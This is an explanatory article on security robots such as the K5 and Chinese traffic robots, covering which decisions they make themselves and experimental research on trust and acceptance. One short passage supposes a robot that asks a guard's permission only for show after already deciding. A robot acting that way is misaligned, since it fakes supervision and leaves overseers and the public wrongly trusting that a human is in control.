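# Autonomous security robots: trust, safety and accountability

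## What is a security robot, and what does it decide for itself?

A security robot is a mobile machine that protects people or property by patrolling, watching, controlling entry or giving warnings. Companies, landlords and police forces use them in car parks, shopping malls, offices, hospitals, airports and streets, usually beside human guards and sometimes in place of them. Most carry cameras, a loudspeaker and a data link to a person elsewhere. They differ in autonomy, which is how far a robot senses, decides and acts without a person's instruction. The word "autonomous" in a maker's brochure is a poor guide to which decisions a robot makes itself. Those decisions affect both whether people trust a robot less when it decides more and who should answer for what it does.

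### The machines in use

The most familiar American model is the K5, a wheeled outdoor robot from the Silicon Valley company Knightscope. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) describes it as 152 cm tall and 181.5 kg. Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot* gives 164 cm and 190.5 kg for the current, fifth generation, with a top speed of 3 mph (4.8 km/h), roughly walking pace. According to Knightscope, it patrols for two and a half to three hours, then recharges for 20 to 30 minutes. Clients rent the robots for $650 to $5,500 a month. The K5 has strobe lights and no weapon, and Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Donaldson that arming the robots is a "bright red line" he will not cross. At least 13 of the 21 security robot deployments since 2015 that reporters traced for 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* have ended.

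Indoor robots do a milder version of the same round, and much of it is caretaker's work. Kingson (2023), in *Robots are your new office security guard*, described five-foot-tall machines that move through office buildings at 3 mph and look for anything from a broken fire alarm to suspicious activity.

Four-legged robots can go places that wheeled robots cannot. Spot, from Boston Dynamics, weighs 75 lb (34 kg), climbs stairs, opens doors and costs about $100,000 or more. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use it, mainly for armed standoffs, hostage rescues and chemical accidents. In that role it scouts more than it patrols. Asylon Robotics offers a four-legged robot, the DroneDog, for private sites such as truck yards and data centres, alongside a remote operations centre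 (*Security Automation*, 2024).

China's newest security robots direct traffic. Hangzhou put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026, at junctions around the West Lake and in the main shopping districts. Each is 1.88 m tall, weighs 98 kg, rolls on wheels and wears a police cap and a reflective vest. The robots make the standard traffic gestures with their arms, in time with the lights. By August, nearly 50 such robots were working in about eight cities, according to eWeek's *China’s Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*. Newsgd reported that Chengdu sent four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots out with its officers in June 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that a humanoid 178 cm tall joined the patrols at the race in November 2026. The Hangzhou traffic robots have "no gun, no power to arrest", according to The Citizen's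 *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*.

### One patrol, step by step

*Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a surveillance robot's work as a cycle of searching, identifying and raising the alarm. A real patrol has more steps, and people handle the first and last.

Before a K5 goes on duty, Knightscope surveys the site, finds a place for the docking station and checks the mobile signal. Installation and debugging then take three to five days each. The robot maps the site using simultaneous localisation and mapping. Software combines readings from laser and sonar rangefinders, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels to work out the shape of the surroundings and the robot's position in them. Satellite positioning plays only a small part, since it works badly indoors and between tall buildings. People decide where on the map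 the robot may go. Carnegie Mellon's *System Summary* describes a student project with Knightscope robots in which an officer uses a dashboard to pick or edit a saved route, perhaps with stopping points that the software has suggested. The system then computes a path that stays inside lanes fixed in advance.

A K5 navigates on its own, steering around pedestrians and reversing cars. A person steps in only to change its schedule or park it.

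Detection also starts with the machine. In the Carnegie Mellon design, software checks data from the robot and from fixed towers every minute for anomalies, such as a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing. Some of these are physical facts, but identifying loitering means guessing why somebody is standing there. Commercial systems also decide which alerts to dismiss. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* advertises software that closes 90 per cent of events before a human sees them. If the software wrongly dismisses a real break-in, the guard on shift won't see the alert and so can't correct the mistake.

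After an alert, the robot drives to the location and the officer's screen switches to its live video. Some systems also give a spoken warning at this point, and Knightscope's robots and cameras can do this automatically before any analyst has looked. The Hangzhou robots give spoken warnings all day. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reports that one told a "gentleman in black" he had stopped past the line, and the rider moved back. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system sends the record to a police warning centre. By late June the 15 robots had given more than 25,000 warnings in about 648 hours of service, or about 39 an hour. The maker's count had passed 170,000 by August, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* (2026).

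These warnings are judgements about particular people, made by a machine. But they are narrow judgements, such as whether a rider is wearing a helmet or a wheel is over the line. Intent is harder to judge, because no camera angle can show whether a man trying car doors at two in the morning is a thief or has forgotten where he parked.

Questions of that sort normally go to a remote guard. At Knightscope, an analyst verifies every event the software forwards and can talk to the person through the loudspeaker. A supervisor then weighs the risk and decides whether to escalate. The contract determines who monitors the feed. A police force may give it to its dispatchers, while a block of flats with nobody to watch its cameras can pay for the company's analysts. In the Carnegie Mellon system, the officer confirms the alert or dismisses it as a false alarm (the example given is a group playing frisbee),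 and the robot resumes its route only after the officer clicks a button.

Humans also handle the response. Guards or police go to the scene while the robot stays put and streams video. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that enforcement in China remains with officers.

On an ordinary patrol, an "autonomous" security robot drives itself and does much of the watching, but it seldom makes the judgement about a person. Knightscope sells the whole arrangement as an Autonomous Security Force, yet it writes that "a machine cannot make the judgment call that matters", and in *Why Our Security Agents Are Owners* (2026) it insists that "The human IS the loop." Knightscope has a commercial reason to say so, since it bought a firm of human guards in 2026. But Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who doesn't sell guard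 services, makes a similar point. She told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can fail "miserably" in situations outside their training data. Robots may still be given more of this judgement, as authorities in Shenzhen plan to use them in drunk-driving checks and in collecting evidence of violations, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*.

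### Why one number for autonomy misleads

Engineers often classify robots by how autonomous they are. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. At the next level, the robot moves by itself, but a person makes the important decisions. At a higher level, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous robot chooses and acts with nobody involved. Decision authority is permission to choose and carry out an action without a person's approval, and it matters most when the action is the use of force.

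The line works tolerably for a machine with one job, but a security robot has several, and Knightscope uses "level 5" in two different senses. Donaldson rates the K5 at "Level 5 autonomy" because it runs without a remote driver. The phrase comes from the scale for self-driving cars, where 5 is the top level and means driving anywhere a human could. That is generous even as a description of the K5's driving, since the robot keeps to smooth surfaces on a surveyed site. In Knightscope's separate seven-level scheme for handling incidents, level 5 is a human supervisor, "the accountable human in the loop". A buyer who hears "level 5" could reasonably picture either a robot that needs no human or a named person with the power to overrule it.

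Looking at each function separately is more informative. The table lists the functions of three working robots and a fictional one, from a film that Gallimore and colleagues made for an experiment. The fictional robot stands at a checkpoint and reads badges. It lets two men in, warns a third, and then turns a dazzling light on him.

| Robot | Moving | Noticing | Warning | Acting against a person |
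|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope K5 | Robot, on a route people set | Software; analysts check what it passes up | Software or analyst | Guards or police |
| Spot in police hands | Operator with a tablet, helped by onboard sensors | Operator, from live video | Operator | Officers |
| Hangzhou traffic robot | Robot, between preset positions | Software | Software | Police |
| Checkpoint robot filmed by Gallimore and colleagues | Stays at its post | Software | Software | Robot |

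No single ranking of these four is right. The K5 covers far more ground unaided than the checkpoint robot, which hardly moves but has the one power most people would worry about.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that researchers also use "autonomy" loosely. Of the 500 papers they reviewed that mention autonomy, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and 235 defined it or implied a definition. They distinguish six forms of autonomy. Operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot runs, was by far the most common, appearing in 178 papers. In intentional autonomy, the robot itself pursues a goal, and in shared autonomy, a person and a robot both pursue it. Non-deterministic autonomy concerns how much people decided before the robot was switched on. Cognitive and physical autonomy concern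 what the robot displays, such as moral judgement or cheating.

The scheme also drops the single line's assumption that 90 per cent human involvement must leave 10 per cent for the robot. A swarm of drones can be very active while its operators are busy too. The scheme may also explain why, of two studies Kim and colleagues cite, one found that more autonomy went with more trust and the other found that it went with less. In their reading, the first study measured how rarely people intervened, and the second measured how much of a mind the robot seemed to have. They did not test this interpretation, but it is a good reason to check what "more autonomous" meant in any experiment on trust.

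People respond to a robot's perceived autonomy, meaning how independent they think it is, which may differ from how independent it actually is. Researchers use this difference in Wizard of Oz experiments, where a hidden person operates the robot and participants may think it acts alone. On the street, the same confusion arises without anyone intending it. Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 and showed them pictures of a K5 edited into an airport, a playground and other places. The participants could not tell how much the robot decided, how much had been programmed beforehand, or whether an operator was steering it. Several supposed it might carry a taser or a gun. Participants worried about errors if they pictured the robot in control, and about the person's agenda if they pictured a human in control. None of the 17 had knowingly met a security robot, so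 the interviews only record what newcomers assume, but most of the people a patrol robot meets are newcomers.

### Trust, and what it is easily confused with

In most of this research, trust means a willingness to be vulnerable to the robot's actions. An office worker trusts a robot in this sense if she is willing to walk to her car at night through a garage that only the robot patrols.

Trustworthiness is a judgement about the robot. Psychologists divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. These are whether people think the robot is competent, cares about their interests, and follows principles they share. An office worker who thinks the robot would spot an attacker, but that its owner put it there to protect the cars, would rate it high on ability and low on benevolence.

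Reliance is a behavior, such as a site manager canceling the night guard because the robot is on patrol. If the robot misses more than he thinks, he is relying on it too much, which researchers call overtrust.

Acceptance is willingness to use a robot or to have it used. Trust is one of several causes of acceptance. A tenant may accept a robot in the lobby because it keeps the service charge down, without counting on it for help. Obedience is different from both trust and acceptance. The rider in Hangzhou who backed up behind the line obeyed the robot, perhaps only because he expected a fine.

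Researchers mostly measure these attitudes with questionnaires. Gallimore and colleagues showed their two-minute checkpoint film to 200 people online, then asked how much they agreed with a series of statements. Ten statements measured trust, labelled "reliance intentions" (for example, "I would rely on the robot without hesitation"). Seventeen more measured trustworthiness on a seven-point scale: six for ability ("The robot is very capable of performing its job"), five for benevolence ("The robot is very concerned about others' welfare") and six for integrity ("I like the robot's values"). To measure acceptance, the researchers asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how much they would want such a robot in each of eleven settings, including a home, a hospital and a military base.

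Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of one scale, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.96 for trust, 0.95 for ability, 0.90 for benevolence and 0.76 for integrity, which is lower but still usable. The lower figure is not very surprising, since it is hard to say what liking a security robot's values would mean. The high figure for trust means that its ten items measure much the same thing, but they measure only a stated intention, from people who watched the robot on a screen and did not have to show it a badge themselves.

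## Do people trust a security robot less when it decides more?

People sometimes trust a security robot less when it decides more, but it depends on what they think the robot is for. In two experiments, researchers varied how much a security robot decides and asked people what they thought of it. In one, people were less willing to accept a more autonomous robot. In the other, which measured trust directly, the effect of decision authority depended on the robot's stated social intent, which is what participants were told about its aims, such as protecting others or itself. Both experiments were online, and participants never met the robot they were judging.

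### More autonomy, less acceptance

The acceptance result comes from *Autonomy Acceptance Model (AAM)* by Ye, Jo and colleagues (2024), which adds autonomy and risk to the technology acceptance model. Researchers have used the original model since the late 1980s to predict whether people will take up a new tool, at first office software. It bases the prediction on two beliefs, that the tool would help (perceived usefulness) and that working with it would take little effort (perceived ease of use).

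In the study, 236 people each watched one video introducing a security robot. They were randomly assigned to one of six versions, which combined low, moderate or high autonomy with a low or high physical risk to humans. Since assignment was random, any reliable difference between the groups should come from the videos and not from the people. Seeing only one version made it harder for viewers to guess that the study was about autonomy, but it also left them nothing to compare the robot with, so a moderately autonomous robot may not have looked moderate to them.

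People accepted the robot more readily if they trusted it and found it useful and easy to use. Higher autonomy tended to reduce acceptance, but the effect differed between robots that posed a low physical risk and those that posed a high one.

Some of these findings support causal claims better than others. Ye and colleagues set the autonomy and the risk themselves, so they have good grounds for calling them causes. But they only measured how useful or trustworthy each viewer found the robot. A viewer who is fond of robots may rate the robot favourably on every scale, so trust and acceptance may rise together even if neither causes the other.

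The risk result is easier to think about as an equation:

acceptance = a + b × autonomy + c × risk + d × (autonomy × risk)

Let autonomy be 0, 1 or 2, and let risk be 0 for the safer robot and 1 for the more dangerous one. Each extra step of autonomy changes acceptance by b for the safer robot and by b + d for the more dangerous one. Risk moderates the effect of autonomy if d is not zero. If d is negative, autonomy reduces acceptance of the more dangerous robot more than acceptance of the safer one. This is the natural guess, because few people mind a harmless robot choosing its own route round a car park, but they have reason to care about each choice made by a robot that can injure someone. A positive d is also plausible, because people might dislike a dangerous robot so much, even with a human operator, that autonomy could hardly reduce their acceptance further.

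A landlord should spend money on human control for the heavy or armed machines first if d is negative. If d is positive, the public would care most about who controls the robots that look harmless.

Research suggests that people trust a robot less when it decides more, at least in the home. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants ranked different types of robot for household chores of varying risk. Among those whose written answers stressed that a task was low-risk, over 90 per cent gave first place to either a fully autonomous robot or one they had programmed themselves. For the high-risk tasks, the fully autonomous robot came last. One participant wanted "full control" from anywhere, to make sure the robot did the job right.

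However, people at home give up their own control when a robot decides more, whereas someone walking past a patrol robot in a car park never had control. For the passer-by, the alternative to the robot's judgement is that of a guard they don't know either. The closest comparison in the household study is a robot driven remotely by an outside operator. Several participants chose it for low-risk tasks because they trusted such operators, or wanted a human involved without doing the work themselves. So people may want a human in control even when it isn't them, but the household rankings are weaker evidence of this than of the wish to keep control for oneself.

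### Why lower acceptance need not mean lower trust

Trust is one of several causes of acceptance, and autonomy may affect the others, so Ye and colleagues' result does not show that people distrust autonomous security robots.

A person can become less accepting of a security robot without trusting it less. For example, a woman visiting a hospital where an autonomous robot has replaced the lobby guard may be confident that it won't run into her and that it would call for help if somebody threatened her. She would still rather have the guard back, because the guard knew where the wards were and needed the job.

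Trust can even rise while acceptance falls. In a hypothetical example on a seven-point scale, moving from low to high autonomy raises trust by 0.3 because the robot seems more capable, and each extra point of trust raises acceptance by 0.5. The gain in trust therefore raises acceptance by 0.15. But people also miss the human guard, which lowers acceptance by 0.40, so acceptance falls by 0.25 overall. A researcher who measured only acceptance might wrongly attribute the fall to a loss of trust.

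A statistical analysis can make the mistake easier. If an analyst uses autonomy and trust in the same equation to predict acceptance, the figure for autonomy shows its effect among people with equal trust, which would be −0.40 in the invented case. That figure leaves out any effect that passes through trust, so it doesn't show whether trust itself went up or down. To find out, the analyst has to compare trust between the people who saw the less autonomous robot and those who saw the more autonomous one.

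Some evidence supports the other routes to acceptance. *Extending the Affective Technology Acceptance Model to Human-Robot Interactions* examined how people's feelings related to their acceptance of a security robot, using a questionnaire and an analysis of what participants wrote and how much. People with positive feelings were more likely to accept the technology, though feeling positive about a machine is different from being willing to depend on it.

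A feeling of losing control is another possible explanation. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (2026) reports four experiments, none with security robots. After a task with the robot, participants played a trust game, in which a player typically shows trust by handing over something of value that the partner may not return. Participants' sense of control was unrelated to their trust in the robot. If the same is true of patrol robots, autonomy could make people feel powerless, and so oppose the robot, without reducing their trust in it.

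The article *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* also treats acceptance and trust as related but distinct, and adds a third attitude, tolerance. Tolerance is resilience to the uncanny feeling of isolation and displacement that people can have around robots they believe, rightly or wrongly, to be autonomous. A commuter with little tolerance might avoid a station's security robot every morning while agreeing that it does its work well.

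The word "acceptance" fits a patrol robot rather badly. The technology acceptance model was designed for people deciding whether to use something, but most people near a security robot are just walking past one that a site manager bought. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, argued that such models fall short for unplanned meetings with delivery robots in the street. Their objection applies at least as well to a robot that watches people. A guard with the dashboard can say whether the robot is easy to use, but it is hard to say what a passer-by should answer. For the passer-by, acceptance is closer to an opinion on whether the robot should be there at all. A landlord or a council would want to know that opinion, but it does not measure the passer-by's trust in the robot.

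### Decision authority and stated intent

In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2024, first published online in January 2022), Lyons, Jessup and Vo asked 340 people to judge an autonomous security robot. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers varied how much decision authority the robot had and described its intent as either benevolent or self-protective. They took separate measures of trust, perceived trustworthiness and the desire to use such a robot.

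Decision authority is narrower than autonomy, since a robot can find its own way around a building and still need a guard's permission before it does anything to anyone. The two experiments illustrate the loose use of "autonomy" that Kim and colleagues described. They varied and measured different things, so neither can confirm or refute the other.

People trusted the robot more when Lyons and colleagues described it as benevolent than when they described it as self-protective. There were also several interactions between authority and intent, meaning that the effect of one depended on the level of the other. Lyons and colleagues concluded that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over whether to act on it. They summarise their results in terms of these effects, not as a general loss of trust in robots that decide more.

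The pattern makes sense if one considers who makes the decision. Suppose a robot at a gate carries a dazzling light but can switch it on only when a guard in the control room agrees. Whether a visitor is dazzled then depends mostly on the guard, and the robot's own priorities hardly matter because the guard can refuse. If the robot can use the light by itself, its priorities are the visitor's best guide to what it will do. A robot that acts to protect people probably won't dazzle her as long as she threatens nobody, but one that acts to protect itself might do so if she stumbles against it.

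People can reasonably say that two robots have different aims without thinking that either has motives. For example, a designer could program one to respond when somebody attacks a bystander and the other to respond when somebody attacks the robot itself.

Lyons and colleagues also found that participants wanted to use the same robot more in a military context than in a public one. This is another sign that people's acceptance of a robot can differ from their trust in it. A military base has fences and badges, and visitors expect armed guards. On a shopping street, which has none of these, a robot that people would trust to do its job may still seem out of place.

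### What an average can hide

It is easy to miss an interaction when looking only at whether average trust rises or falls. The numbers below show average trust on a seven-point scale and are invented, not taken from Lyons and colleagues.

| Stated intent | Low authority | High authority | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Self-protective | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Average of the two | 4.3 | 3.95 | −0.35 |

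People trust the benevolent robot 0.1 points more when it has more authority, but they trust the self-protective robot 0.8 points less. The size of the interaction is the difference between those changes, 0.9 points. The bottom row of the table averages the two changes into a fall of 0.35 points, which neither robot shows.

The same table shows what Lyons and colleagues meant about intent. The benevolent robot scores only 0.2 higher than the self-protective one under low authority, but 1.1 higher under high authority, so the gap again grows by 0.9. "Authority hurts trust mainly when the robot protects itself" and "intent matters mainly when the robot has authority" describe the same pattern.

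The average fall of 0.35 also depends on the experiment's equal split between benevolent and self-protective robots. Experimenters like equal groups because they make comparisons more precise, but robots in a real city may not be evenly split. If operators described eight robots in every nine as benevolent, the small rises would cancel the large falls, and the average effect of authority would be zero. Most companies would presumably describe their robots as there to protect people, so the experiment's average would exaggerate the problem for most robots on the street and understate it for any robot that people believe is guarding itself.

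Chance could also explain some of these changes. Suppose 340 people took part, 85 for each version of the robot, and their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.3 points. The standard error of each change, roughly how much it would vary between repeats of the experiment, would be about 0.2. The fall of 0.8 is four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise of 0.1 is only half the standard error and could easily be. The results would therefore suggest that authority damages trust in the self-protective robot and has little effect on trust in the benevolent one. They would not show that people like a benevolent robot better when it has more power.

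A company can change a security robot's stated intent without touching its software, for example by putting "here to keep you safe" on its side. If people respond to the words, they will trust the robot more although it behaves exactly as before. The more authority the robot has, the more the words would affect trust. Lyons and colleagues conclude that transparency about a robot's intent and authority will influence trust. That is true, but the influence is only good if the statement is accurate. Otherwise, people are likely to trust the robot too much. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), an earlier experiment, varied both the robot's stated intent and its reliability, which is harder to fake for long.

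### How much the online experiments can show

The main weakness of the evidence on trust is that a person watching a video at home is not vulnerable to the robot in it. In the checkpoint experiment by Gallimore, Lyons, Vo and colleagues, viewers could watch the film as often as they liked, but the man whom the robot dazzled had one chance to work out what he was supposed to do.

Gallimore and colleagues deliberately chose onlookers because they wanted public opinion without the bias of people who had just dealt with the robot directly. That choice is reasonable for studying acceptance, since citizens form views on police dogs and speed cameras without having encountered them personally. It is harder to defend for studying trust, because the people whose trust matters most are those facing the robot.

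The sample may also be unusual. Gallimore and colleagues' participants had an average age of 37, and 63 per cent were men. The invitation they answered began, "the world is in the middle of a robotics revolution", and people who found that boring or alarming may well have ignored it. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, a difference between their reactions to a more and a less autonomous robot can be real even if the sample is unusual. But older people, or people whom security guards often stop, may not react the same way.

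People can also act differently around a robot than they say they would. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* reports that a 2024 online experiment at the university found that people underestimate how much risk they are willing to take. The experiment concerned robots moving through crowded places, not security work. If the finding carries over to security robots, questionnaires will make people seem warier of them than they are when they encounter one.

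Ye and colleagues' experiment was also small. Its 236 participants, spread evenly, make about 39 for each version of the robot. That is enough to detect a fairly large overall difference between low and high autonomy. Showing that this difference changes with risk takes much more data, because it means comparing one difference with another. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change at the 5 per cent threshold, the two differences would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations apart. Adjusting for people's other answers could lower that somewhat, but it would still be a big effect by the standards of attitude research. Perhaps risk does matter that much, but when a small study finds such a big effect, it is often partly due to chance, and a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

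The robot's appearance could also affect trust. In *Human Security Robot Interaction and Anthropomorphism*, Ye and Robert (2023) showed 60 people one of three robots in virtual reality, in either an indoor hallway or an outdoor car park. Participants rated Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, higher than the Knightscope robot on ability, integrity and desire to use. The setting made no difference. Ye and Robert did not vary autonomy, but their result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that show only one robot. Autonomy may reduce trust in a friendly-looking humanoid by a different amount than in a large, bollard-shaped robot.

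It is also unclear how autonomous viewers believe a robot is. *Toward RAPS* (2024) introduces a questionnaire, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, which treats perceived autonomy as a combination of acting with intent towards a goal and doing so without outside control. Its developers tried it on a robot that sometimes acted less autonomous than it was, to keep a human teammate better informed, and the scores reflected the change. The validation is preliminary, but experimenters could use such a scale to check whether people who watched a "high autonomy" video actually saw the robot as highly autonomous.

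The same trick could cause trouble in security work. If a robot asks a guard's permission only for show, after it has already decided what to do, people might accept it as they would a supervised machine, even though the guard isn't really supervising it.

### Meeting the robot in person

No one seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. Some newer research on trust in security robots looks at other causes. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) is about robots that can offer people rewards, and *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) is about whether robots treat people fairly.

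The closest recent test of perceived autonomy in a face-to-face meeting used a Pepper robot as a home companion. For *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2026), Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues invited 33 people to a house at the University of Hertfordshire and asked them to imagine they were checking on a friend's home. The researchers told 16 participants that the robot acted independently and 17 that a human operator controlled it. An operator actually controlled it for everyone, to keep its behaviour the same.

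Some of the robot's requests would suit security work. It first asked for identification, and 13 of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous showed an identity document, compared with 12 of the 17 who thought a person was in control. It then told them to feed and water a cat. They could choose between a bottle of red liquid and a bottle of clear liquid labelled as diluted cleaning solution, and the robot recommended the clear one. Thirteen people in the autonomous group filled the bowl, as did 11 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences for playing Sudoku, asking the robot for help or joining it in a dance.

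On an eight-point trust questionnaire, the groups differed significantly on one of four dimensions. People who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere, at 6.36 against 5.16, which is the opposite of what one would expect if autonomy itself destroyed trust. But the result is fragile, because four separate tests at the 5 per cent threshold have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The reported p-value of 0.038 is above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that statisticians often use to correct for this.

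Unlike the other group, participants in the remote-control group were also shown the operator's control room at the start, and before each task they watched the operator come in, adjust the robot and announce that it was ready. Seeing these repeated adjustments may have made the robot seem less sincere, so the lower rating could be a reaction to the interruptions as much as to remote control.

The lack of a difference in behaviour does not prove much either. With 16 or 17 people in a group, a study will usually miss an effect on ratings smaller than about one standard deviation, and effects on yes-or-no choices are even harder to detect. Fallahi and colleagues showed that researchers can vary people's beliefs about a robot's autonomy, keep everything else the same and observe how people behave, at least if the researchers drop the check-ups. Nobody seems to have done this with a security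 robot that can refuse to let a person through a door. A fair test would also vary what people hear about the robot's purpose, because Lyons and colleagues' results suggest that an experiment that varied only authority could average two opposite reactions into a small one.

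## Does autonomy lower trust in other kinds of robot?

Autonomy has lowered trust in other kinds of robot in some studies and raised it in others. The effect seems to depend largely on what the person is doing with the robot. People who use a robot to get a job done tend to trust it more when it does more of the job itself, while people who only watch a robot or walk past it tend to prefer one with a human in control. This pattern is tentative because there are few studies and they measured different things.

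### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into average effects. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, one of the first meta-analyses on trust in robots. Ten had usable correlations, and eleven had usable comparisons between groups. They used Cohen's d for the comparisons, which measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

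The robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, had the closest link with trust, with an average correlation of 0.34 and an average d of 0.71. For attributes such as the robot's personality and how near it was, the figures were 0.03 and 0.47. People's own characteristics hardly seemed to matter, though few studies had looked at them.

The 0.71 for performance is less certain than it looks because it comes from only two studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), the longer version that Hancock and colleagues wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists every result they used. One of the two studies varied reliability. The other, by Tsui, Desai and Yanco, contributed results on how a robot moved, and its participants mostly trusted slow robots more than fast ones. "Performance" therefore includes moving slowly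 as well as working reliably.

In their meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues counted "level of automation" as one item under performance and never calculated an average effect for it. Fallahi and colleagues, who ran the Pepper experiment in a house in Hertfordshire, incorrectly write that the meta-analysis found that higher autonomy tends to increase trust.

The army version lists four correlations between level of automation and trust, all positive (0.18, 0.25, 0.68 and 0.86). But they come from only three studies, and the highest is from a survey of pilots' opinions about cockpit automation, which most people wouldn't consider a robot. The list also includes contrary evidence from Tsui and colleagues, who found that people tended to trust a human operator more than a robot acting without an apparent operator. It gives six effects for the type of robot in that study, from −0.94 to +0.42,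 but doesn't match them to particular comparisons, so it is unclear how strong the preference was.

Two later meta-analyses do not report a general effect of autonomy among their headline results. An average would be of little use anyway if autonomy raises trust in some situations and lowers it in others. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) drew on 30 studies that compared conditions and found similar average effects for features of the automation (0.53) and of the people using it (0.49). The earlier impression that people's own characteristics hardly matter was probably due to a lack of studies. *Evolving Trust in Robots* updated the 2011 analysis and added several factors to its three groups (human, robot and context).

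### When the robot works for the person

The clearest gains in trust come from experiments in which a person and a robot share the controls. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), participants guided a remote robot along a path while software did some of the steering. They trusted the robot more when the software did more of the steering, but the robot also followed the path better in those cases, and the researchers think participants noticed. Because autonomy and competence increased together, the experiment cannot show that people value autonomy for its own sake.

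*Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024) compared low, medium and high autonomy in a task with target rings of varying difficulty. Trust rose with each increase in autonomy (p = 0.002), and autonomy accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in trust. Trust tended to be lower for harder rings under high autonomy, while difficulty made no general difference under low or medium autonomy. This pattern may be chance, because the test for an interaction between autonomy and difficulty was not significant, but it would make sense if people blame the robot for a hard task only when the robot is doing most of it.

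Both experiments measured trust by asking people how reliable and capable the robot was. Those questions are about ability, and a person can think a robot steers well without knowing whose interests it serves.

A robot can also gain trust by taking the initiative, even if the results are no better. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) was a pilot study of a social robot with no hidden human operator. One version adapted its conversation and offered help without being asked, and the other gave only direct answers when prompted. People trusted the first version more, provided they and the robot could communicate adequately, although overall accuracy on the task did not reliably differ.

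### When people only watch

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, found the opposite reaction among people who had no job for the robot. They showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the others the robots could only follow commands.

People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety (which psychologists call realistic threats) and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat helped to explain these attitudes statistically, and realistic threats often explained them better.

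The experiment tested a rather extreme kind of autonomy, in which robots could disobey people. A patrol robot can choose its own way around a parked car and still return to its dock when its owner tells it to. The viewers may have reacted to the disobedience rather than the independence. Złotowski and colleagues also asked about robots in general, and someone who is worried by the spread of robots may still trust the one that cleans the floor at work.

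Believing that a robot is highly capable seems to help an operator trust a robot arm, but it may alarm an onlooker. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues compared reactions to an android, which closely resembles a person, with reactions to a less lifelike humanoid. People who had heard that the robot could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks found robots more threatening after seeing the android than after seeing the humanoid. Without that information, the two robots seemed about equally threatening.

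People may also have both reactions at once. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, gave German students one of two descriptions of a home robot called VIVA and analysed the answers of 163 of them. In the less autonomous version, the owner tells VIVA to play an afternoon playlist. In the more autonomous version, VIVA notices the owner nod and suggests some music. The researchers asked for positive and negative views separately, then combined them into a score for mixed feelings. The usual formula is:

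ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive view and N the strength of the negative one. Someone who rates both at 6 gets a score of 6, and someone who rates both at 1 gets a score of 1. On a single scale from bad to good, both people might tick the middle box, although the first feels torn and the second doesn't care.

VIVA's autonomy did not change this score, but students who read about the more autonomous robot said they felt more torn. That difference was no longer significant after adjusting for their experience with technology and willingness to use it, so the result does not show that autonomy causes mixed feelings. Still, a middling trust score for an autonomous robot is hard to interpret because it could reflect mixed feelings.

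### One robot with two descriptions

The Pepper experiment avoids one problem with the shared-control studies. A hidden operator controlled the robot for every participant, so the supposedly autonomous robot was no more skilful than the supposedly remote-controlled one.

Participants who thought the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere. They also gave it slightly higher scores on the other three trust scales: capability (5.85 against 5.10), reliability (5.62 against 5.13) and ethics (6.01 against 5.88). These three differences were not significant, but they don't suggest that autonomy lowered trust.

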